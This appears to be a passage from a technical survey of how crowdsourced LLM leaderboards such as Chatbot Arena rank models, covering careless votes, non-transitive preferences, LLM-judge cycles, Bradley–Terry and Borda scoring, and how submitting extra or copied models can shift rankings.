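With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places. Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which suggests that chance caused much of the movement. On average, random votes pull every win rate toward 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models but doesn't change their expected order. When 10% of votes are random, a 64% win rate becomes 62.6% and a 100-point lead shrinks to about 90.

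The noise that comes with the random votes reorders the models. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the file, or roughly 1,900 battles each. By a rough calculation, noise shifts the score of a model with that many battles by about 4 points in either direction, which can move it several places where scores are close. Zhao and colleagues report one result for each setting, without a range from repeated draws, so the five-place change may be larger or smaller than usual. None of the three models was near the top. The experiment is good evidence that middle ranks are unstable, but it doesn't measure how often careless voting would change the leader.

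The 10% figure is also a supposition, since Zhao and colleagues say that no study had measured how visitors to such sites behave. Assuming purely random voting may be too optimistic. Someone who doesn't read the answers may still prefer the longer one, which would help some models more than others.

### Why careless votes are hard to find

Zhao and colleagues argue that looking for people who disagree with everyone else would not work well as a way for a site to remove careless votes, because people who read carefully also disagree. When two answers are about equally good, a careful vote looks the same in the data as a random one.

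In an illustrative test, four computer science undergraduates compared answers from pairs of models to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students were keen on the subject, had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They judged the thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the pairs and criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance. Agreement was low even when they compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o.

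This study shows why a filter based on agreement could throw out honest votes. It was small and used deliberately subjective questions, so it doesn't show that careful people disagree as much about code or arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues also object to treating honest disagreement as noise. If people split evenly over two answers, the split is accurate information about how the models compare on that prompt, and deleting it would exaggerate the difference between them. Such prompts become a problem when they make up most of the data and the prompts on which models really differ have little influence.

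Examining voters is more promising than examining single votes. People who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so a site could build a ranking from each person's votes and check whether it resembles everyone else's. This requires a fair number of votes from each person, so it is of little use for visitors who vote only twice.

### Why MT-Bench held up better

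Changing the top places on MT-Bench required removing a far larger share of votes than in any of the arenas. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's design. They suggest that its 80 carefully written questions, many about reasoning and mathematics, separate models more clearly, and that its 58 expert raters, mostly graduate students, make fewer odd choices.

The explanation is plausible, but the paper's figures suggest that the raters are only part of the reason. In the September 2025 version, an LLM judge also rated the MT-Bench answers. Changing the top-ranked model then required removing 27 of 2,180 votes, or 1.2%. With an LLM judge on Chatbot Arena, it required removing 4 of 34,297, or 0.01%. By this measure, MT-Bench was about 100 times more robust even without human experts.

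Dataset size accounts for part of the difference, because the same number of removals is a larger percentage of a smaller dataset. In the study's tennis data, removing only six matches changed the top player, but those six were 2.2% of the 278 matches. After the researchers took the closest rivals out of Chatbot Arena, changing the top place took 63 removals, not so far from the 92 for MT-Bench. The 63 were 0.1% of the original Chatbot Arena dataset, while the 92 were 2.7% of the MT-Bench dataset.

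The models also differed, so the study can't isolate the effect of better questions or better raters. Doing that would require the same models and similar numbers of votes in both settings.

### Proposed repairs

Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are as well as which answer they prefer. The site could then give less weight to votes cast with low confidence, which would require only a small change to the existing fitting procedure. This would help with close calls, but less when a voter who reported being certain clicked the wrong answer by mistake.

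They also propose sending specialized prompts to people with the relevant knowledge, having mediators review crowdsourced judgements in more detail, and grouping prompts by type so that models are compared on similar tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking for short written reasons, which might make careless visitors think again or not vote. They would also collect ratings of separate qualities or of parts of an answer, and give more weight to prompts that distinguish well between models.

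Most of these repairs require more work from volunteers, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge could drive them away. If a longer form halved the number of votes, margins of error would widen by about 40%, and the remaining votes would have to be much better to compensate. Splitting prompts into smaller groups also widens the margins, because each group gets only a share of the votes.

The easiest proposal to carry out is to run the deletion test before publishing a ranking, as Huang and colleagues recommend. The test takes minutes and requires nothing new from voters. A leaderboard could show, next to the margin of error, how many votes would have to be removed to change each place. A reader who saw a 2 beside first place would know not to choose between the top models on rank alone.

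## Non-transitive preferences: when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

If most users prefer model A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, the majority preferences form a cycle. Every possible ranking of the three models then puts some model above one that beats it, so no number of votes will settle their order, although enough votes will settle a close race between two models. Preferences that never form a cycle are called transitive.

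### Weak and strong transitivity

Votes produce win rates, so transitivity comes in several strengths. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The conditions differ in what they require of A against C:

| Condition | Rule for A against C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | A wins more than half | Above 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two win rates | At least 60% |
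| Strong transitivity | At least the larger of the other two win rates | At least 70% |
| Product rule | The other two odds multiplied together | Exactly 77.8% |

Win rates that obey the product rule also meet the other three conditions, but the reverse is not true. If A beat C 65% of the time, strong transitivity would fail, but the ranking A, B, C would still match the majority preference in every pair. Only a failure of weak transitivity means that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Researchers use "non-transitive" and "cyclic" for a failure of any of the four conditions, so a paper that reports non-transitive preferences may not have found such a cycle.

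### Where cycles come from

Chance can produce a cycle even when the underlying preferences are transitive. If three models are equally good, each match-up is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible sets of winners are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. If A leads B by 10 rating points and B leads C by 10, the majorities still form a cycle about 21% of the time with 100 decisive votes per pair, about 5% with 1,000 and close to 0% with 10,000.

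One person can also produce a cycle by judging different pairs on different features. Say answer A has no errors, B has one and C has two, while C is the clearest and A the least clear. A reader who overlooks a difference of one error picks the clearer answer, so B over A and C over B. But the same reader notices a difference of two errors and picks A over C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of ways to train models on human preferences, attributes cycles in human preferences to this kind of shift. Arena's votes can't show such a cycle directly, because a visitor sees only two answers to a prompt.

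Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose three voters rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B by two votes to one (the ABC and CAB voters), B beats C by two to one (ABC and BCA), and C beats A by two to one (BCA and CAB). The Marquis de Condorcet set out this voting paradox in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation back to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century.

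The same arithmetic works with prompts in place of voters. Everyone might agree that the right ranking is ABC for coding, BCA for fiction and CAB for translation. If each task makes up a third of the prompts, A beats B in two thirds of all battles, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds.

Vote totals look the same whether users disagree or prompts differ, but the remedy depends on the cause. More votes remove cycles caused by chance, and separate rankings for coding, fiction and translation remove those caused by differences between prompts. Disagreement among users would call for separate rankings for groups of users. If users focus on different qualities in different comparisons, they would need to read more closely or rate accuracy and clarity separately.

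### What the Bradley–Terry model does with a cycle

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and each pair has fought 100 battles. Every model has won 60 battles against one opponent and 40 against the other, or 100 of its 200 battles. The totals are identical, so all three models get the same Bradley–Terry score, and the predicted win rate for every pair is 50%.

Each prediction is wrong by 10 percentage points, and collecting more votes does not reduce the error. A reader would conclude that the models are equally good, even though anyone choosing between A and B has good reason to choose A.

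The equal scores also depend on equal numbers of battles. If A fought B ten times as often as either fought C, the basic fit would put A first, C about 30 points behind and B another 30 points behind C, even though C beats A. This order would result from the schedule of battles. Arena reduces this effect by giving less weight to frequent pairs.

### Evidence from human votes

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether any set of scores could have produced real Arena votes. Xing used the public file of 57,477 votes that Huang and colleagues used for their deletion test, dropped the ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest group of models connected by those pairs had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

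The method converts each pair's win rate into log-odds, which under Bradley–Terry equal the difference between the two models' scores. Xing found the scores whose differences came closest to the observed log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes, and measured the share of the variation that these scores left unexplained. That share would be 100% for the three models that each beat the next 60% of the time, and zero for win rates that obey the product rule.

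The leftover share was 4.2% in the Arena votes. Random variation in votes can also produce a leftover share, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, with the same number of votes for each pair. The leftover share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of them. Under this model, the probability of a share of 4.2% or more was 0.008.

So the single-score model is slightly wrong for these votes. Predicting votes from the best-fitting scores instead of the actual win rates loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote (the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit). A rough correction for noise reduces the loss to about 0.0013 bits. In a cycle of three models where each beats the next 60% of the time, the loss would be 0.029 bits per vote, about 22 times the corrected figure.

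For win rates near 50%, a loss of 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points, or 15 Elo points, in the predicted win rate for a pair. That error is minor for a ranking that spans hundreds of points, but it is twice the gap between the top two text models in November 2026.

The result is fairly robust. It holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It weakens to p = 0.06 when each tie counts as half a win, and disappears if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. Xing attributes this to dilution by uninformative votes. No particular cycle stands out. The most extreme set of three models was about 3 standard errors from what the product rule requires, which is unsurprising given the number of sets.

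Xing's explanation is that voters have limited attention. They may miss a large difference in quality if it takes effort to see, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer, and vote as if the answers were about equally good. If this happens more for some pairs of models than for others, no set of scores fits all the results. In one of Xing's examples, scaled to 100 battles per pair, A is the best model but beats B and C only 60% of the time each, because voters often overlook what makes it better. B's advantage over C is obvious, so B wins 88% of those battles. B then has 128 wins and A has 120, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first even though A beats it.

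That example contains no cycle, because A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Only strong transitivity fails. The same is true of the near-copies studied by Bakshi and colleagues, who found that votes between two versions of one model are more lopsided than the scores predict. This breaks the product rule but never changes which version wins. Xing's test would count either effect as cyclic structure, so its result is good evidence against the product rule but weak evidence that Arena's majorities form cycles. Xing also acknowledges that pooling votes across many prompts and people could alone explain the result.

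Gharat and colleagues looked for actual cycles. They checked which conditions the observed win rates met in four small sets of Arena data:

| Type of task | Weak | Moderate | Strong | One model beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Making images | No | No | No | Yes |
| Understanding images | No | No | No | Yes |

Both image tasks had cycles. In image understanding, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all the others, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner can't be part of a cycle because it never loses, so every cycle in these data lies below first place.

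Some of the cycles rest on win rates too close to 50% to trust. Among the eight image-generation models, model B beat D in 52% of votes, D beat C in 52%, and C beat B in 51%. Reliably distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 4,900 decisive votes, and a 51% win rate takes about 19,600. Chance often produces cycles among models this close. The failures of strong transitivity need the same caution, since small errors in three win rates can easily push one of them below the required figure.

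### Evidence from LLM judges

Cycles are easier to look for in an LLM judge, because a researcher can show it every pair of answers to the same prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) does this with AlpacaEval, an automatic test that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. AlpacaEval never compares the ranked models directly with each other, so its ranking relies on the judge's preferences being transitive.

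The study covered 20 models and used two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each pair of answers, the researchers recorded the probability the judge assigned to each. They ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the results, because LLM judges often favour an answer for its position. They then took sets of three models and counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences violated transitivity.

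| Gaps in strength among the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large, then large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small, then small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common among models of similar strength. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, they occurred at much the same rate however far apart the models were in strength, and that rate was close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the answers reversed GPT-3.5-Turbo's choice in at least one of the three comparisons, so most of its cycles probably had little to do with the answers themselves.

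Position bias does not explain every cycle, because GPT-4-Turbo still produced some on prompts where the order of the answers never changed its choices. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model applies different criteria to different pairs when answers are close in quality, much like the reader who switches between accuracy and clarity. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing it to declare ties increased both.

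Counting cycles does not distinguish a narrow failure from a total one. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, there is a cycle whether it gives A a 49% chance against C or no chance. The researchers therefore added a graded measure. They used the product rule to predict each of the three probabilities from the other two, then measured the average distance between the predicted and actual probabilities. Under GPT-4-Turbo, two rows of the table have the same 4.0% cycle rate, but the average distance was 0.122 for the three models with a small gap followed by a large one and 0.112 for the three with two large gaps.

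Almost all of these cycles cancelled out when the researchers averaged over prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, none of the 1,140 possible sets of three from the 20 models had a cycle in its overall win rates. A few cycles appeared when the researchers ran each comparison once, with the answers in random order.

The choice of baseline still changed the ranking. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the product rule, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo ranks above GPT-4o, although the two tied when compared directly. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models held the same position in every ranking. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Some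 of these changes would occur even with perfect transitivity, since every win rate comes from a limited set of prompts.

Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other (a round-robin tournament) and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. Cycles remain in the data, but each model's score then reflects 19 opponents instead of one. They compared the rankings from both methods with Arena's human ranking of September 2024, after correcting the judge's preferences for answer length. With the round-robin, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. This means that, of the 190 pairs among 20 models, the number ordered differently from Arena's ranking fell from 17 to 13.

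That gain is real but modest, and some of it may come from having far more data with 19 opponents than with one, rather than from handling cycles. Correcting for length made a bigger difference, raising AlpacaEval's rank correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%. The human ranking is also an imperfect standard, because it too relies on a single score per model.

In a full tournament, adding one model to a list of 20 takes 20 match-ups instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduced this number by choosing each opponent according to the results so far, as in a search that halves the remaining range at every step. A new model then needs about five match-ups, and the final rankings correlated with Arena's almost as well as those from the full tournament.

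### Several consistent orders inside one judge

A language model learns from text by millions of people with conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues suggest that it may therefore behave like Condorcet's three voters, with several preference orders that are each consistent on their own but form cycles when combined. They asked seven open models to choose repeatedly between items in sets of 50. The tasks were to pick the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a driving dilemma, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

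Chawla and colleagues first checked whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the choices. They ranked the items by average win rate and took every set of three in that order. Whenever the top item beat the bottom one less often than strong transitivity requires, they recorded the shortfall, and they then compared the average shortfall with what a single noisy ranking would produce. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order of the options fixed. In the driving dilemmas, for example, the model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

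They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. It works as if the language model picked one of up to five sets of scores at random before each choice, and then chose according to those scores:

P(A beats B) = Σ w_k × [ r_k/2 + (1 − r_k) × P_k(A beats B) ]

Here w_k is the share of choices that follow order k, P_k is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability under that order, and r_k is the chance of a purely random pick. If the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are equally common and there is no randomness, the result is Condorcet's cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

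To guard against overfitting, Chawla and colleagues held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their results from the rest. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single set of scores. The gains were largest for the driving dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. One order was enough to describe some models, while others behaved as if they had four or five.

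A model can have several orders without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its fitted orders, which together covered 41% of its choices, and 41st in its most common one. Population is a matter of fact, so this is a recurring mistake. The equivalent in a judge of AI answers would be an error about a particular topic that appeared in some comparisons but not others.

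None of the four tasks involved judging AI answers, so the study offers a possible explanation for the cycles that Xu and colleagues found but doesn't test it. Chawla and colleagues note that their data can't distinguish a mixture of orders from random errors that are correlated across items, and that they have no evidence apart from the choices themselves that the fitted orders exist.

### Do models of cycles predict votes better?

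If cycles were important on Arena, a ranking model that allows for them should predict votes better than one that doesn't. A simple version gives each AI model a position on a plane, x and y, as well as a score:

log-odds(A over B) = s_A − s_B + (x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B)

The term in brackets can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. Three models with equal scores, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.68, would each beat the next 60% of the time.

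Bakshi and colleagues fitted a model of this general kind to Arena votes, along with other flexible models, including one based on Xing's idea that the scale of the scores varies from pair to pair. They measured log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gave to the actual result. Plain Bradley–Terry with an allowance for ties had a log loss of about 1.51 bits per vote. The flexible models improved on this by at most 0.0003 bits, and they did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of AI models that were not in the data used to fit them.

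Votes are hard to predict by any method, which makes every improvement look small. Giving equal chances to a win, a loss and a tie would lose 1.58 bits, and the scores and tie rates together reduce that loss by only 0.07 bits. But the flexible models' extra gain is only 0.4% of that reduction, which fits well with Xing's estimate that perfect knowledge of every pair would add about 0.0013 bits per decisive vote. There is little cyclic structure to find, and the flexible models captured only a small part of it.

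An average can hide a serious error in a few places. If 1% of the votes came from cycles of models that each beat the next 60% of the time, and all the other votes obeyed the product rule, a statistical model that captured those cycles perfectly would also gain only about 0.0003 bits per vote. The failure on unseen pairs is more informative, because it shows that the flexible models had not learned a pattern that carried over from one match-up to another. Sparse data may be part of the reason, since most pairs of models in Arena's log have few votes or none, whereas Chawla and colleagues could sample every pair of items repeatedly.

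### Reading a ranking when cycles are possible

Cycles are a minor problem for the overall order of an Arena ranking. The clearest departures from the product rule do not involve cycles, and the cycles that appear are mostly among models with similar records, whose order was uncertain anyway. First place needs a separate check, because Xing's example shows that the fit can rank a model first even though another model beats every rival. A site could check this by publishing the leader's direct results against its closest competitors.

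Someone choosing between two particular models has more reason to consult their head-to-head record. If reducing win rates to a single score per model typically introduces an error of about 2 percentage points, the head-to-head record becomes the better guide at roughly 550 decisive votes, when its random error falls to the same size. Below that number, the scores are usually more accurate. The pairs in Xing's data had about 200 votes each, so for most of them the scores would have predicted the next battle better than the head-to-head record.

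When three candidate models really do form a cycle, a buyer can often break it by looking only at battles on the kind of work the model will do. For example, a cycle that comes from mixing coding, fiction and translation disappears when a buyer who needs a translation model counts only the translation battles.

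## How adding a model changes the order of the others

Adding a third model to a leaderboard can reverse the order of two models already on it, even if nobody changes their mind about either one and the preferences contain no cycle. One of the older models may do better against the new model than the other does. Because the site fits all the scores together, those results affect the gap between the older two.

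### Two kinds of independence

Theorists use the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different requirements.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce (1959) applied the idea to individual choices. If a reader picks answer A twice as often as answer B when only those two are on screen, the reader should still pick A twice as often as B when answer C is added, even if C takes some choices from both.

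The economist Kenneth Arrow (1950) applied this requirement to a published result. As Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) define it in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, if every voter compares A and B the same way in two elections, A and B must finish in the same order in both, whatever the voters think of the other candidates. They show that this is equivalent to requiring that the remaining candidates finish in the same order whether one removes another candidate, C, from the ballots before counting or from the result afterward.

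Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes allow only an indirect test of Luce's requirement. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the votes can show whether the product rule, a consequence of that requirement, holds. If it does, the ranking passes Arrow's test once there are enough votes. Otherwise, the ranking can fail Arrow's test even when every vote between A and B stays the same.

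### How B overtakes A

Suppose 100 voters each have a consistent ranking of three models:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | B | C |
| 27 | B | A | C |
| 18 | B | C | A |
| 30 | C | A | B |

If every voter judges every pair once, A beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 52 to 48, while B beats C by 70 to 30. A beats both rivals, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and there is no cycle. The totals still put B first once C has joined:

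| Model | Wins without C | Wins with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 107 |
| B | 45 | 115 |
| C | – | 78 |

A leads B by 35 Elo points before C joins, but B leads A by 19 afterwards. The new scores imply that B wins 53% of its battles against A, although it still wins only 45%.

Model A ranks above model B when only the two are compared, because it wins 55% of their votes to B's 45%. Adding model C puts B ahead, because B wins 70% of its votes against C and A wins only 52%. With three models and equal votes per pair, the order of A and B reverses when B's win rate against C exceeds A's by more than A's margin over B. Here B does 18 percentage points better than A against C, and A's margin over B is only 10 points.

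These numbers badly break the product rule, which predicts from the other two results that A should beat C 74% of the time, not 52%. Xing's analysis implies a typical error on Arena nearer 2 percentage points, and with errors that small, a third model can reverse the order of two models only if they are already close. The top two models in November 2026 were that close, since their 7-point gap amounts to a margin of 2 percentage points. If the site had only one other model, the runner-up could overtake the leader by doing just over 2 percentage points better against that model than the leader did.

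### The Borda count in the scores

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Each of the 27 voters with the order BAC gives B two points, A one and C none. Across all 100 ballots, B gets 115 points, A 107 and C 78, the same totals as in the table of wins.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random, Bradley–Terry scores rank options by their average win rate against all the others, which is the Borda order. The paper is about the reward models that companies use to train chatbots, which rely on the same formula. It examines the effect of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data, such as who the voter is. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues,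 2026) gives a version of the result for a finite number of votes, provided every pair has the same number of votes.

The proof relies on the fact that, in the basic fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If B's score is higher than A's, the formula predicts that B will do better than A against every other model and win more than half of their own battles. This makes B's predicted total higher, so its actual total must be higher too. Sorting by score therefore gives the same list as sorting by total wins.

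A voter who ranks B directly above A gives B one point more than A. If the voter puts C between them, B gets two points more. Only the 18 voters with the order BCA do this, and their 18 extra points for B turn A's 10-point lead into an 8-point deficit.

The economist Eric Maskin's proposal to relax Arrow's condition offers one defense of this result. He would let the number of candidates a voter ranks between A and B count as a sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. According to Sana and colleagues, this weaker condition can single out the Borda count. On this view, C is relevant because it reveals that some of B's supporters think A is much worse. The argument is less convincing for an arena, where the apparent strength of a preference depends on which models companies happen to have submitted. If C's maker released two more models just like it, the same 18 voters would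 count as having an even stronger preference.

Arrow also proved that with three or more candidates, any rule that ranks them from voters' rankings and respects unanimous preferences must either break his independence condition for some sets of ballots or copy one voter's ranking. Rules can still differ in how badly they break the condition. Sana and colleagues measured this by removing one candidate at a time, recording how far the order of the rest changed as a share of a complete reversal, and subtracting the average share from 1. The three-model example scores 0.67, because removing C reverses the other two while removing A or B changes nothing.

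By this measure, the Borda count does fairly well. In a 2022 local election in Renfrewshire, Scotland, it scored 0.93, against 0.73 for the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses. Across 1,070 Scottish local elections, it scored highest more often than any of the other four rules studied. Most of these elections had six to nine candidates, and voters ranked several of them on one ballot, so the result is better evidence for the Borda count as a voting rule than for the stability of arena rankings.

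### The schedule of battles

The match with the Borda count depends on equal votes per pair. With unequal votes, how often each pair meets can determine the order even without a cycle. Suppose all three win rates stay the same, with A beating B 55% of the time. If A and B meet twice as often as either meets C, the basic fit puts A ahead by about 3 points. If they meet ten times as often, A leads by 27. The fit can't match all three win rates, so it comes closest on the pair with the most votes.

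Favouring informative pairs saves votes, but when the product rule fails, a site's pairing policy also affects the scores the fit converges to as votes accumulate. If the rule held, the policy would affect only the margins of error.

Arena gives less weight to pairs that are compared often, which moves the fit back toward the equal-votes result. In the example, that result favours B. The ranking still depends on which models are on the site.

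### Taking models out of the Arena record

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's standing depends on which other models are included. They used a public file of just over 100,000 real Arena votes on 55 models, most of them from the summer of 2024. For each model, they looked for the family of other models whose presence raised its standing most and the family whose presence lowered it most.

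The researchers applied Arrow's test on a larger scale. They fitted scores to all the battles and removed a model family from the resulting ranking. Then they deleted that family's battles, fitted the scores again and compared the two rankings. Including the most influential family moved other models one to four places up or down.

Claude models had the strongest effect. Including them lowered 12 models and raised 10 others more than including any other family did. Fleisig and colleagues think this is because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been in more battles than any other model, about 14,000 compared with 10,000 for the next. Including Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone moved six models up by one to three places. Some models also ranked higher when the rest of their own family was included. Claude 3 Sonnet rose two places this way, as did a modified version of Google's Gemma 2.

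Deleting a family of models also deletes many battles, and any large deletion would shift a ranking somewhat. To allow for this, the researchers removed the same number of battles at random. Random removal explained some of the movement, but the gains from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command-R families were larger than it could produce. The researchers then repeated the comparison with single models instead of families. For 38% of models, the presence or absence of one other model gave a larger boost than random removal could.

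This is reasonable evidence that the choice of models in the comparison affects their order, but the 38% figure is probably less exact than it looks. The random comparison used only five trials for each removed model, which is a small number for finding the largest shift that chance can cause. The study also searched for the most influential model in each case, which tends to select results that are extreme partly by chance.

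The file also contains only about 1% of the text votes that Arena had collected by November 2026. With so few votes, gaps of one to four places can reflect very small differences in score. In a related experiment, Fleisig and colleagues found that the easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

### Deliberate additions and harmonic weighting

Anyone who can submit models could in principle exploit this to change another model's rank. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, adding copies of a well-chosen existing model usually raised another model by one to seven places, and in one case by 15. They didn't try this on the live site.

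The simplest protection is to refuse to accept many similar submissions at once. Another proposal is to change the scoring to a method based on the harmonic Borda count, which Nauru uses in its elections. That count gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so candidates near the bottom of a ballot have little influence on the order of those at the top.

Arena's voters don't submit full ballots, so Fleisig and colleagues adapt the idea. They rank the models by head-to-head results and give each win by the model at rank r this weight:

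w = (1 − β) + β / r

At β = 0, every win counts as 1, as in the ordinary fit. At β = 0.75, a win by the top model still counts as 1, but a win by the tenth counts as 0.325.

| β | Largest boost from added models | Average boost | Agreement with the ordinary order (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

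The middle setting cuts the largest boost almost in half but slightly raises the average boost. Even when nobody is cheating, it changes the order of about 40 pairs among the 55 models (a Kendall correlation of 0.946). It also gives more weight to wins by highly placed models. If the first and tenth models each win half of their battles against each other, the method treats the first as having won about 75% of them, so its scores no longer translate into win rates.

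### What copies do

Companies often release several similar models for ordinary reasons, and their effects on the ranking add up. In the three-model example, adding C turns A's 10-win lead over B into an 8-win deficit. Adding an exact copy of C, with the same results, would widen the deficit to 26.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard fit used in chatbot training has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate. Their repair gives less weight to options that closely resemble others. If C and its copy each counted half, they would together affect A and B about as much as C alone. B would still lead by 8, because the repair removes the effect of extra versions of C but not the effect of C itself.

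Copies of a model can also help the company that enters them, even if the product rule holds perfectly. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to a lottery ticket. Two identical models receive different votes, so one will usually score higher by luck, and the company can advertise that one. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters three copies instead, its chance rises to 3 in 12, or 25%.

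The gain depends on the margin of error. With 2,000 votes per copy, the better of two copies scores about 4 Elo points above its true level on average, and the best of five about 9 points.

Adding a copy of a model also changes the competition for the other models, which could hurt the copy's maker. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. If a model has a real but uncertain chance of winning, adding one more copy therefore helps its maker when there are enough models and enough votes per pair.

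Simulations based on Arena's leaderboards of 1 January 2026 used the published scores as the true scores and generated new votes from the Bradley–Terry model. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Gains were largest in categories such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and smaller on the main text leaderboard. The best and worst models gained almost nothing, because fewer rivals have scores close to theirs.

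Hays and colleagues propose a fix called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own models before the results are known, and no model may then score higher than one its maker ranked above it. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model with a true score of 1,500, and they come out at 1,492 and 1,508. The company's best score is 1,508 under the present system. Under the proposal, it is 1,508 only if the company happened to rank the higher-scoring copy first. Otherwise both copies get 1,492. The company's best score would therefore average 1,500, no better than with one copy.

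In the simulations, using each company's ranking of its own models removed nearly all the benefit of copying and brought the overall ranking closer to the true order, even when companies made moderate mistakes. Very poor self-rankings cancelled the improvement, so the researchers also describe a version that uses a company's order only where the confidence intervals overlap. Their guarantee assumes that companies submit everything at once, but on a live site, a company could add models later and revise its list after seeing the scores.

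### Votes between near-copies

To measure how much more lopsided votes between near-copies are than the scores predict, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

log-odds(A over B) = k × (s_A − s_B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A higher k means more lopsided votes. At k = 1.37, an expected win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

| Relationship | Votes from 2023–2024 | Same votes, ties as half wins | Newer votes, 2025 |
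|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Two sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Meta's Llama 3 models show the effect. The 70B version beat the smaller 8B version in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, but their results against the same other models implied a win rate of only 60.3%. These rates correspond to leads of about 105 and 73 Elo points.

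The effect is fairly well supported. It remained when Bakshi and colleagues looked only at English prompts, dropped each model's first weeks on the site, or gave every model a separate score each week. Its size is less certain, as the half-wins column shows, and the estimate for versions is based on only 17 pairs. The newer file shows an effect in the same direction but is too small to be conclusive on its own.

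A likely explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses. When two unrelated models answer a prompt, one may suit that user or topic much better, which can hide a difference in general quality. Two versions of one model tend to suit the same users and topics, so any difference in general quality decides the vote. Pairs whose answers used similar wording also had more decisive votes, which fits this explanation.

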